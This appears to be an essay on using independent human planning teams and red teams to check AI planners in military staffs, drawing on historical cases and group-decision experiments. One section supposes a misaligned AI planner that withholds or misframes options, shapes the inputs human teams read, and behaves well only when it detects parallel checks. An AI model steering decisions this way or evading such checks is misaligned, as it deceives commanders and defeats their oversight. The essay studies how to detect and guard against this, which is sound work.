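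At the staff college, an AI agent wrote the problem statement, the mission statement and the proposed criteria. According to Small Wars Journal, the two statements were clearer and more concise than the students' own. That clarity is useful, but it also makes the AI's framing more likely to carry over into a rival plan, since a tired staff will be glad to adopt a well-written problem statement. A rival team should therefore receive the original order and write its own problem statement, even if the result is clumsy.

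Intelligence summaries are harder to avoid. Every team in a headquarters has to plan against the same enemy, and few planners have time to read every report. In the staff college trial, the agent that assembled the final briefing had no access to the original documents and worked only from what other agents had written. Anyone who planned from that briefing would have missed whatever the agents had left out.

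*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how this can get worse over time. If commanders use the same data systems to choose an action and to judge its effects, the systems' picture of events can end up confirming itself. The UK handbook's check on information quality begins with listing every source and judging whether the range is wide enough. As a remedy, a rival team could do this for the three or four reports on which the plan most depends, without mounting a complete second intelligence effort.

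Even if a human team works in isolation and develops a different plan, the staff may score that plan on criteria that the AI planner proposed along with its own options. The human plan will then tend to lose, because the criteria suit the AI's options. To prevent this, the commander can fix the criteria before either set of plans exists, which is already the intent of Army doctrine.

Scoring a rival plan by its resemblance to the machine's would defeat the plan's purpose, because every difference would lower the score. In the staff college trial, the AI briefing scored 60 percent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. Resemblance was a reasonable measure there because the trial was testing whether AI could do the students' work.

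Planners who work without the tool can still plan the way it does. An officer who has spent two years editing its drafts knows what its plans look like and may reproduce them. Wilcox and Metcalf expect users to think less critically as they become comfortable with AI, and they want planners' training to show them models failing. The UK handbook advises putting some intelligent non-specialists on a red team. For a rival plan, it would also help if a few members had had little contact with the tool.

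A red team may also use AI in its own work. The brigade's executive officer had an AI tool write pointed questions for planning meetings, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. The staff found such questions useful, but this one tests only how the plan would cope with a change in timing and leaves its main idea unchallenged. If the same model also drafted the plan, its review may miss the assumptions in its own draft. Switching to another company's model would remove only part of this risk, because different models can share blind spots.

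### How much a second team can add

A simple probability model shows why these leaks matter. Suppose the machine's set of options misses the best plan with probability p = 0.30. The human team is somewhat worse and misses it with probability q = 0.40. The probability that both miss is

pq + φ√(p(1−p)q(1−q)),

where φ (phi) is the correlation between their misses. If φ is 0, a miss by the machine says nothing about whether the humans will miss too. The more often they fail on the same problems, the higher φ gets.

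| Correlation of misses (φ) | Both miss the best plan | Gain from the human team | Gain if the commander recognises the better plan half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Without a human team, the best plan is missing in 30 cases out of 100. A fully independent team supplies it in 18 of those. A team at φ = 0.5 supplies it in only about 7, and a team at φ = 0.8 in none, because it misses the best plan every time the machine does. The human team is equally good in all three rows, which differ only in how much its failures overlap with the machine's.

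These numbers are invented. To estimate real ones, a headquarters would need many exercise problems on which judges agreed about the best plan. The model also leaves out how much better one plan is than another.

Keeping the teams apart does not bring φ to zero, because some problems are hard for everybody. Suppose half of all problems are easy and half are hard. The machine misses the best plan in 10 percent of the easy problems and 50 percent of the hard ones, while the humans miss it in 20 and 60 percent. Their average miss rates are still 30 and 40 percent. Even if neither team influences the other, both will miss in 16 percent of cases, instead of the 12 percent expected if their misses were independent. This corresponds to a φ of about 0.18.

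Wilcox and Metcalf saw students and an AI system make the same omission in another exercise at the War College in July 2025. The students had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the AI system brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the model's inability to reason beyond its data, but the students overlooked Taiwan too, so the scenario is at least as likely a cause. The lead facilitator, who had watched earlier classes overlook Taiwan, noticed the omission.

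The correlation between the planners' failures and the machine's can also be negative. Planners who use dialectical inquiry start from the machine's plan, so they are not independent of it. But because they search where the machine did not, they may succeed on problems where it fails. At φ = −0.3, both would miss in only about 5 percent of cases. However, planners who have read the machine's plan may produce a variation on it, which raises φ. A headquarters with enough people could run a sealed team first and have it write a deliberate counter-plan afterwards.

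The last column of the table assumes that the commander recognises the better plan half the time, which is possible only if the plan reaches the commander. In 2013, Gerber's team at Central Command questioned the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that the Assad government in Syria would soon fall. Planners acknowledged the alternatives but had no process for turning them into formal plans and no duty to show them to decision-makers. The team had found something the planners had missed, but in the model's terms the chance of recognition was still close to zero.

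Gerber suggests borrowing a rule from the US intelligence agencies, which since 2015 must present credible alternatives and document why they set those alternatives aside. Such a rule would at least ensure that the commander sees the rival plan, but much would then depend on character. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that "the willingness to say no" is what headquarters now lack most.

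### Error, habit and deliberate steering

A machine can leave out the best plan for three different reasons, and a rival plan is not equally good at exposing them.

In the simplest case, the machine gets a fact wrong, misreads the order or miscalculates a distance. A rival plan based on other evidence will then differ from the machine's on a specific point, such as whether a road is open, and the staff can send someone to check. One comparison may be enough to reveal the error. But if both plans rely on the same faulty report, their agreement will only make the error look better supported.

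Narrow habit is harder to detect, because each plan may be sound on its own. The machine keeps producing one kind of solution because of its training, its instructions or the way its designers scored it. Talbert describes an exercise in which an AI system monitored hotel cameras for a role-player. He left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the software gave that camera's images a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The system had ranked the images by what it had learned to look for, and had not malfunctioned.

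A single rival plan offers an alternative to a habit in the machine's planning, but it doesn't prove that the habit exists. To prove that, a headquarters has to keep its sealed plans and compare them with the machine's over many exercises. If the AI planner chose the shortest route in nineteen problems out of twenty and the human teams did so in eleven, someone should ask why. The shortest route may usually have been best, but the pattern would still be worth knowing about because an enemy who spotted it could prepare for it.

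The third possibility is deliberate steering by a misaligned planner, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its users did not give it. It could omit an option, describe it badly or pair it with a false assumption so that the commander chooses what the system prefers. The trials that Wilcox and Metcalf and the brigade's officers describe contain errors and habits but no deliberate steering. Steering needs separate treatment because the failures would not be random. The planner might do excellent work on ninety-nine orders and mislead the staff on the hundredth, so an average miss rate of 0.30, or even 0.01, would be a poor measure of the risk.

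If an AI planner deliberately withheld a good option, a rival plan would at first show only the omission, which looks exactly like an error. Staff would have reason to suspect intent only if they saw a pattern, such as omissions that all favour the same outcome. If the system could detect when people were planning in parallel, it could behave well on those occasions. A headquarters guarding against this would run some comparisons unannounced and keep all signs of them out of the data the system can read.

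Parts of the UFMCS checklist for detecting enemy deception also apply to an AI planner. The checklist covers motive, opportunity and means, past practice, conflicts between sources, and whether someone controls a source. Nobody can readily establish software's motive, but the staff can work out its opportunity to deceive. If the AI planner also writes the problem statement and the intelligence summaries, it can lead the human team to miss the same plan it left out of its own options. Giving the team material the AI didn't write therefore matters more against steering than against ordinary error. The same checks would help if an enemy had tampered with the system or its data.

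### When the human plan is worse

Busy planners can object that a human plan made in a hurry will often be worse than the machine's, that making it takes hours subordinate units need, and that it might persuade the commander to make a worse choice. Gerber reports similar complaints about red teams, along with the worry that constant challenge would harm cooperation among planners.

The model gives a rough estimate of the danger of being misled. It assumes that the machine offers the best plan 70 percent of the time, that the commander would always choose that plan unless a human plan misled them, that φ is 0.5, and that the commander recognises a better human plan half the time. The human team then improves about 3 decisions in 100. The team would do more harm than good if its plans also led the commander to reject the best plan in more than one in twenty of the cases where the machine offered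 it. With fully independent teams, the limit would be about one in eight. The objection is therefore serious, especially where the teams share most of their inputs.

Suppose a weak human team misses the best plan 60 percent of the time, but its misses are unrelated to the machine's. In 12 cases out of 100, it will supply the best plan when the machine has missed it. A better team whose misses correlate with the machine's at φ = 0.5 will do so in only 7. A headquarters choosing people for a rival team should therefore give at least as much weight to what they have read as to how skilled they are.

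A human plan can be useful even if the commander does not adopt it. If the AI planner has assumed that a bridge is down, even a bad human plan that crosses it gives the staff a reason to check. If a patrol finds the bridge intact, the staff can discard the human plan, correct the assumption and run the AI planner again. The final plan may then be one that neither the staff nor the AI planner had at first, a benefit the probability model leaves out. Using the human plan this way also lowers the risk of misleading the commander, who receives a question to settle instead of a weak plan that might look appealing.

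Comparing the plans helps only if someone traces the difference between them back to an assumption. A staff that scores the human plan, sees it come last and moves on has done the extra work without learning why the plans differ. The difference may also come from a mistake by the human team, such as a misread map, and then tracing it will have wasted an hour.

Gerber answers the objection about delay by arguing that a false assumption does far less harm if it is found in the briefing room than on the battlefield. That is convincing for the plans Gerber worked on, which commands revise over months or years, but less so for a brigade that has to issue an order tomorrow or a Marine unit with six hours. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must give way when seconds count, as in missile defence, but would keep them for irreversible decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence has made a similar concession.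 Its current handbook puts less weight on formal red teams than earlier editions did, because they take time to set up and staffs are overstretched, and it teaches quick techniques that anyone can use.

A shorter version of independent planning would follow the same logic. Two officers take the original order and a few of the original reports, and spend an hour writing down the problem and their assumptions before they see any of the machine's output. They may not produce a plan, but they can compare their page with the machine's, and the next reconnaissance patrol could check any assumption on which the two differ.

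## Historical cases of red teams and devil's advocates in military planning

Armed forces and intelligence services have used red teams and devil's advocates to guard against human error for half a century. In the best-documented cases, people rather than an AI planner had framed the decision, and the dispute was usually about an intelligence estimate or a new way of fighting, not a choice between courses of action. The cases are still useful because they record what happened after someone produced a rival view, whereas Gerber's team at Central Command only got as far as producing one in 2013.

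### Israel's devil's advocate office

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, had assumed that Israel's neighbours would not start a war they could not win. After an official inquiry, Aman set up a small unit to challenge its assessments. Israelis call it the devil's advocate office or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase for the opposite view.

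As Kuperwasser (2007) describes it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, the devil's advocate office in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, is well placed to challenge the directorate's analysts. Its staff are experienced officers whom the analysts respect. They criticize the analysts' papers, write counter-papers, and examine unwelcome developments that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Their memos go straight to the director of military intelligence and to all major decision-makers, so the analysts can't hold them back. Kuperwasser headed the Research Division, whose work the office criticizes, and the office's staff might describe the relationship differently.

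Aman's analysts can also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser says senior officers don't criticize those who do, yet analysts seldom use the option. He suggests this is because the official assessment already includes their views, but analysts' caution about their careers would explain it equally well.

An early episode suggests that such caution would have been reasonable. Gendelman's *Zero-Sum Intelligence* retells it from a history of Israeli intelligence. Haim Yavetz, a researcher in the new office, argued that Egypt had not given up the military option and was misleading Israel about its intentions. Scores of analysts rejected the paper, and some attacked Yavetz personally. Aman's director, Shlomo Gazit, was furious and reminded the analysts that they had dismissed the chance of war just before the 1973 attack. But Egypt signed a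 peace treaty with Israel in 1979, so Yavetz may well have been wrong. An office like this has to survive being wrong fairly often, since its job is to argue for views that most experts think unlikely.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 book on the office's first five decades, reports that the office was most effective when the head of Aman trusted its chief. The book, written with access to Aman's internal documents, also found that confrontation could backfire. Analysts who feel attacked may stop including the critics in their discussions, and the critics then miss details and make mistakes that are easy to dismiss. More dialogue, which the book recommends, would keep the critics informed but also expose them to the analysts' framing.

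The office's best-known test came in September 2023. Aman believed that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, wanted quiet. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report that the head of the office disputed this four times in one week. The officer sent written notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, and also made the case at an annual strategy session and, on 27 September, at a meeting attended by the head of military intelligence. Hamas attacked ten days later and killed about 1,200 people.

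The office therefore had both access and time, but it may have lacked detail that others had. In the passages the report quotes, the officer predicted a confrontation "soon", reasoning from regional politics, above all the progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia. As far as the public record goes, the devil's advocate made only this general argument. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote an email from a sergeant in the signals intelligence unit who warned that Hamas had rehearsed a specific invasion plan. A lieutenant colonel replied, "It sounds imaginary to me." The sergeant had evidence but little standing. Hanauer and Connell found that Aman left dissenters outside any formal process of analysis. Such a process might have combined the sergeant's evidence with the devil's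 advocate's standing.

A former head of the office similarly thinks that a strategic warning must draw on all sources and not on selected raw reports, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Gendelman writes that Aman's new chief, Shlomi Binder, instead decided to make the office an independent division with the same rank as the Research Division. This may help the office get evidence, but a lack of rank does not explain why four warnings to the most senior people had no effect.

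By the 2023 book's standard, the office succeeds if it creates competition between interpretations, whether or not its assessments come true. That is fair to people who must argue for improbable views. But the office arguably met this standard in September 2023, which makes it a poor test of whether the safeguard works.

### An American office that never opened

US intelligence had also failed to predict the 1973 war, and its director, William Colby, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how Colby's staff tried out a devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and spent most of that year interviewing managers about a permanent arrangement.

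Most of the managers opposed using a devil's advocate. They thought that analysts should argue out their differences while drafting, that deadlines were often too short, and that a person known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second view that the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who oversaw the national estimates, added that majorities are sometimes wrong but it is rash to assume they always are. Richard Shryock, who had led the inquiry into the 1973 failure, wanted a challenger more for the analysts' benefit than the policymakers'. He thought it should be someone who neither shared the analysts' preconceptions nor read all the current reporting.

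In February 1975, Colby received a compromise proposal under which a senior officer would act as devil's advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or liable to have very serious consequences if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it. The staff study had already noted that managers were readiest to accept the kinds of challenge least likely to have a real impact. A headquarters that lets its planners design the check on their own AI planner should expect them to favor similarly weak checks.

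### Team B and the choice of challengers

A year later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, forced the same agencies to face an outside challenge. It believed they were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. Colby put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to a competition in 1976. On each of three subjects, a Team A of government analysts would face a Team B of outside experts working from the same classified intelligence. Bush and a committee of the board picked the outside experts.

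Marchio reports that the teams on Soviet air defences and missile accuracy worked constructively and without publicity. The third Team B, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined the much broader subject of Soviet objectives. It produced what Marchio calls a "lengthy polemic" intended to discredit Team A. Someone promptly leaked the report, and opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, used it in their campaign. Parts of it proved wrong, including the forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

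Pipes's team had an audience and did not depend on the agencies for promotion. But the board that demanded the exercise had helped to pick people who shared its suspicion of Soviet intentions, so their disagreement with Team A was predictable. A rival team can avoid the analysts' framing and still share its sponsor's. The same could happen in a headquarters if officers who already disliked the AI planner chose the rival team.

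The two quieter teams are a useful comparison because they had the same sponsor and the same arrangement, but each worked on a technical question that evidence could largely settle. The subject may explain why they behaved better, although their members and leaders differed too. Their better behavior doesn't show whether their estimates were more accurate than those of the government analysts.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

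The US military's most famous red team played the enemy in a war game run in the summer of 2002 by US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting. The game cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. The Blue side, representing the United States, tried out new concepts, including a formal method of analysing the enemy as a set of linked systems. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side, which represented a Persian Gulf state.

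Van Riper knew American doctrine well and had received Blue's ultimatum, so he expected an attack and struck first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, then launched a mass of cruise missiles and small boats. In the simulation, 16 American ships sank, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the ships and continued the exercise. They later told Red to leave some of its air defences exposed and ruled out some of its tactics. Van Riper gave up command partway through and complained that it had become scripted.

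The command's decision to restart the game was reasonable. Thousands of troops were waiting to train, and ending after a few days would have wasted most of the money. Critics of Van Riper add that the simulation let small boats carry implausible weapons and put the fleet unrealistically close to shore. Restricting Red afterwards is harder to justify, because the command also presented the exercise as a test of its concepts. In its final report, which became public years later, the command acknowledged that the limits on Red had ensured a Blue victory.

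As a retired officer, Van Riper could object publicly without risking a promotion. But he did not control the rules, and the command that had developed the concepts decided what counted as a result. Staffs face the same problem on a smaller scale when one team runs the AI planner, sets up the war game and scores the rival plan.

### The reviews before the bin Laden raid

By the spring of 2011, CIA analysts had spent months studying a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where they thought Osama bin Laden was hiding. Nobody had seen his face. Some put the probability that he was there as high as 95 percent, but they had built the case themselves. In late April, Michael Leiter, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, gave a few analysts who had not worked on the case a few days to review the evidence.

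The red team received the same file and looked for other explanations, such as a different fugitive. None fitted the evidence better than bin Laden, but the team was less confident that it was him, with estimates as low as 40 percent. Leiter reported this to President Obama on 28 April, at the meeting where Obama heard the final advice. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and approved a helicopter raid the next day. US forces killed bin Laden on 2 May.

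This review met most of the requirements. The reviewers were new to the case, worked for a different organization from the original analysts, and got their answer to Obama before he decided. Yet they do not seem to have changed his decision. They proposed no new option, because military planners had already prepared a raid, a bombing and a drone strike. The review may have helped Obama choose among these. If there is an even chance that a house holds the wrong man, a raid has an advantage over a bombing because soldiers can find out who is there.

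The outcome is weak evidence of the review's quality. Bin Laden was in the house, so the analyst who put the probability at 95 percent was closer than the reviewer who put it at 40. If someone else had lived there, the same review would now be remembered as a warning that the president ignored.

### The rise and closure of the Army's red team school

In 2004 the US Army founded a school to train red teams, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, after the early stages of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had exposed rigid thinking among commanders. The school's flyer, *Red Teaming*, gives red teams four duties: challenging assumptions, doing independent analysis, examining courses of action and finding vulnerabilities. It places them on the commander's special staff, outside the plans cell. The Army added the code 7J to graduates' personnel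 records so that it could assign them to red-team posts. Gerber recalls that within a decade many of the combatant commands had adopted similar methods.

In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, which called for red teams separate from the intelligence staff. Joint Publication 5-0, the manual for joint planning, later covered red teams in its main text and an appendix. According to Gerber, both documents encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review. Neither document stopped commanders from disbanding the teams, and many commands have since kept only red cells that imitate the enemy.

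By then the Army was turning from counterinsurgency to preparing for war with Russia or China. Coffee or Die Magazine reported in 2020 that the Army was defunding the school to use its $2.5 million budget "for other priorities". In the same week, the Pentagon awarded a university consortium on hypersonic weapons up to $20 million a year. The school closed in 2021, and Gerber writes that no successor took over its role. Instruction now consists of scattered courses and online modules.

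Oren's count of 235 positions, from September 2024, is out of date. Garri Hendell, writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge in August 2026, reports that the Army formally removed red-team posts from its divisions in September 2025. A division that wants a red team must now put one together from officers with other jobs, while headquarters are also losing staff. Hendell thinks the practice survives informally in some units and could also continue in the Army's innovation projects, though these mostly concern equipment.

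Oren found 61 mentions of red teaming in the Marine Corps planning manual and ten in the Army's, which runs to more than 400 pages. The Air Force's operations manual devotes two paragraphs to it and limits red teams to playing the enemy. These counts are a crude measure of practice, but they suggest how often planners who follow the manuals will be told to look for a second opinion. Special Operations Command still teaches red teaming, and the Navy is building a larger organization for it under its intelligence arm.

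### Whether the Army should bring the school back

Oren wants the Army to reopen the school and attach the 7J code to existing planning jobs, from battalions up to corps, which would require training but few new posts. Gerber would devote fewer resources to the lower levels. Commands that constantly revise plans for major wars, such as Indo-Pacific Command, would keep a permanent red team, while Africa Command or Space Command could borrow reviewers for big exercises. Every planner would take a basic course, perhaps only two hours long, and every revision of a plan would include a required check of its assumptions. Gerber's version seems easier to sustain, because a battalion with only hours to plan has little use for a specialist in lengthy group exercises.

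One graduate, logos52, calls the closure "100% justified" in *On Red Team's Closure*, a post on a personal blog. logos52 argues that the school's methods assumed busy leaders could behave like a permanent think tank, and that its sessions sometimes left them hesitating over events nobody could foresee. Language models can now generate dozens of challenges to a plan in minutes, so in this view the scarce resource is the judgment to tell which challenges matter and when to stop. logos52 would have kept about a fifth of the programme, built around fast drills in critical thinking.

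The criticism of the methods is convincing, and the UK Ministry of Defence reached a similar conclusion when it moved towards quick techniques. The argument from AI is weaker. In Israel in 2023 and at Central Command in 2013, people had already produced the rival view, but nobody with authority acted on it. Making challenges easier to produce would not have helped, and might have hurt, since a commander who receives forty objections can more easily ignore the one that matters. If judgment is the scarce resource, that is a reason to train people in it, though perhaps not with the old school's curriculum.

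### Why famous cases mislead

Writers on red teams tend to cite disasters in which nobody challenged the plan and successes in which somebody did. Relying on a retired general's account, Oren credits red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division in Panama in 1989. He also counts the deception that protected the Normandy landings in 1944 as red teaming, although the Army did not teach red teaming until decades later. He argues that red teams could have kept the Army from misidentifying the enemy's centres of gravity (its main sources of strength) in the Iraq War. Each claim may be true, but together they leave out plans that failed despite a red team and plans that succeeded without one.

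This can be misleading. Suppose an army makes 100 plans, assigns red teams to 20 of them, and 30 percent of plans fail whether or not they have a red team.

| | Plan succeeds | Plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| With a red team | 14 | 6 |
| Without a red team | 56 | 24 |

Red teams make no difference here, but someone who looks for failures without a red team and successes with one will still find 38 examples, enough to argue persuasively that red teams work.

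People also tend to remember the warnings that came true. Gerber's two examples from Central Command are both doubts that proved right. The Afghan government fell in 2021, and Bashar al-Assad held on in Syria until 2024. To judge the team, one would also need to know which of its doubts proved wrong. The same applies to the Israeli office, whose duties include describing disasters that nobody expects. If it warned of war every year, it would eventually be right. Its four notes and speeches in 2023 are weaker evidence of foresight because outsiders cannot see how many similar warnings it issued in quiet years.

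Even a complete list of cases would not show whether red teams improve plans, because commanders decide which plans get one. A commander who asks for a red team may already be more open to criticism, and might have caught the error anyway. Another may ask only when a plan already looks weak, which would make red teams appear to cause failure. Experiments that assign dissenters at random avoid this problem, but their subjects are more often students than generals.

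### Access, careers and timing

Despite those limits, some conditions recur often enough to be worth building into a safeguard. The most obvious is access to the decision-maker. Obama heard the reviewers' doubts from Leiter in person, whereas Central Command's planners had no duty to pass on their red team's alternatives. But access isn't sufficient. In Israel the memos reached everyone who mattered, but the public accounts describe no rule requiring recipients to answer them. The rule Gerber proposes borrowing from the intelligence agencies would close that gap in a headquarters, and a commander could also require planners to state what evidence would change their minds. For the river crossing, the answer might be "an engineer's report that the southern bridge can carry trucks", which a patrol could get.

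Challengers also need careers that don't depend on the people they criticize. Van Riper had retired, Pipes had a university post, and Leiter's analysts answered to Leiter. Yavetz, by contrast, worked beside the analysts who attacked him. Aman later decided to make its office a civilian body, which may loosen the tie to military promotion. An Army major on a rival planning team would have similar independence if someone other than the chief of plans wrote the major's evaluation. Team B shows that it also matters who picks the challengers.

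How early a red team must start depends on its task. Leiter's reviewers started only days before the decision and could still be useful, because their question was narrow and the options were ready. Van Riper attacked early in the war game, but by then the command had spent two years and a great deal of money preparing to demonstrate its concepts. A reviewer can revise a probability on the last day, but a team that is meant to supply a rival COA has to start at about the same time as the AI planner, because the COA needs its own routes, supplies and orders.

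## Experiments on assigned dissent in human groups

In most experiments on assigned dissent, groups of students work on a business problem, some with an assigned dissenter and some without. The groups with a dissenter usually make better decisions but like the experience less. When researchers have compared assigned dissenters with people who really disagreed, real disagreement has mostly worked better.

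### Better decisions, less contented groups

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups settle a question of business strategy by devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or discussion until they reached a consensus. Both kinds of structured argument led to better decisions than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers, who resemble staff officers more than most subjects do. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry did about equally well, and both again led to better decisions than consensus. Members of these groups reported rethinking their own assumptions more than members of consensus groups did, but they accepted the group's decision less readily. With practice,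 groups using any of the three methods made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted more favourably. A headquarters that drops devil's advocacy after one slow and unpleasant trial may be giving up too early.

Structured argument seems to work by making better use of group members' existing abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's recommendations with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used either kind of structured argument did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. A staff that talks until everyone agrees may produce work little better than its average officer would have produced alone.

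Charles Schwenk pooled the existing experiments on assigned dissent in a 1990 meta-analysis. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, cite it to support the view that assigned-dissent techniques generally improve group decisions.

Only dialectical inquiry requires a counter-plan, as the management researcher Richard Cosier notes, but criticism can also lead a group to look for alternatives. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) report an experiment in which groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and recommended better ones than groups that used dialectical inquiry or relied on expert advice. For *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task.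 Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, but those using dialectical inquiry finished their plans sooner.

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from five decades and found that laboratory experiments favour devil's advocacy while case and field studies favour dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad notes that the field studies involved managers and leaders, whom the experiments left out. People may take a counter-plan seriously because a leader asked for it. But an organization that tries dialectical inquiry on a real decision can't see what it would have decided without it, so field studies may overstate the method's benefits.

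### When each officer knows something different

Greitemeyer and colleagues note a limitation of the older experiments, which gave every member of a group the same information. The devil's advocate may simply have helped each person think harder about facts they all had. In a headquarters, by contrast, the engineer may know how much weight the southern bridge was built to carry, the intelligence officer how old the damage report is, and the logistics officer that the bridging equipment is running late. None of them alone would know enough to reject a crossing in the north.

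A hidden profile is a problem in which the best choice becomes apparent only when people pool facts they hold separately. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues built one around an airline's choice of a new pilot. Groups of three students chose among four candidates, and each student saw only six of each candidate's ten traits.

| | Candidate C | Each of the other three |
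|---|---|---|
| What one member sees | 3 good traits, 3 bad | 4 good traits, 2 bad |
| What the group knows together | 7 good traits, 3 bad | 4 good traits, 6 bad |

In pretests, 87 percent of the people who saw all the traits chose candidate C, compared with 11 percent of those who saw only one member's share.

Discussion only partly corrects this, because groups dwell on what everyone already knows. The students mentioned 79 percent of the facts they all had and 55 percent of the facts that only one of them had. An AI planner could make this worse, because its plan becomes shared information once the whole staff has read it, while the engineer's knowledge of the bridge remains unshared.

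Assigned dissent helps somewhat with hidden profiles. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion. These groups also had more personal friction (affective conflict), which the researchers thought might make the decision harder to carry out. Based on similar experiments, the researchers expected a devil's advocate to help less when the best choice was more deeply hidden.

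Greitemeyer and colleagues tried a more elaborate procedure. Each of three members argued for one of three alternatives, and they swapped roles until everyone had argued for all of them. Over four problems, these groups brought out more and more of the facts that only one member knew, while groups in free discussion showed no such increase. Yet their decisions did not improve significantly with experience, so a procedure can bring out what one officer knows without getting the staff to reconsider its plan.

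### Groups that really disagree

In the pilot experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues assigned no roles. They asked each student for a preference before the discussion, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members disagreed. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 percent) chose the right one. When the members disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26 percent) did, and when one member favoured the right candidate, 26 of 42 (62 percent) did.

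Disagreement therefore helped even when nobody started with the right answer. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 3 to 35 percentage points. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71 percent of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for groups that agreed. In one unanimous group, the members named their favourite and stopped without exchanging any information.

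The jump from 26 to 62 percent is the stronger argument for independent planning. Officers who disagree about when to cross in the north will sometimes discover the southern bridge, but it helps much more if one of them already wants to use it. However, the researchers could not randomly assign students to favour the right candidate, C, and those who favoured C on partial information may have been unusual in other ways.

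Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared real and assigned dissent directly in *Productive conflict in group decision making*. They put 201 employees and managers from companies and public organizations into groups of three. In some groups all members favoured the same alternative, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers observed whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the alternative they favoured. Real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, partly through its effect on members' confidence. According to a summary of this research by Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), a devil's advocate still helps, but less than real disagreement does.

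### The same words from a role-player

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues scripted the arguments in their experiments, which ruled out the possibility that sincere dissenters do better simply because they argue better. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two such experiments, in which groups of four communicated through computers.

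In the earlier experiment, participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured less than $150,000, while a supposed fellow member argued for much more. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it. Afterwards, everyone listed their thoughts about the case. People who faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of their own position.

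Nemeth concludes that using a devil's advocate has the opposite of its intended effect. The reported evidence supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter rather than with no dissenter.

In the later experiment, published as *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) used a management problem to compare a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know the advocate's view. After eight rounds of discussion, they listed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced any of the advocates. The advocate's private opinion made no difference, so even an advocate known to agree with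 the assigned position lost the benefit of sincere dissent by accepting the role.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, whereas Schweiger and colleagues measured decisions. The results are compatible if an assigned advocate is better than no dissenter and a sincere dissenter is better still.

### Why listeners discount an assigned opponent

Nemeth's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with someone whose mind they can't change, and an advocate playing a part will keep playing it whatever anyone replies. Nemeth repeats this point in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A sincere dissenter also shows courage and conviction, which may make listeners wonder whether they are wrong.

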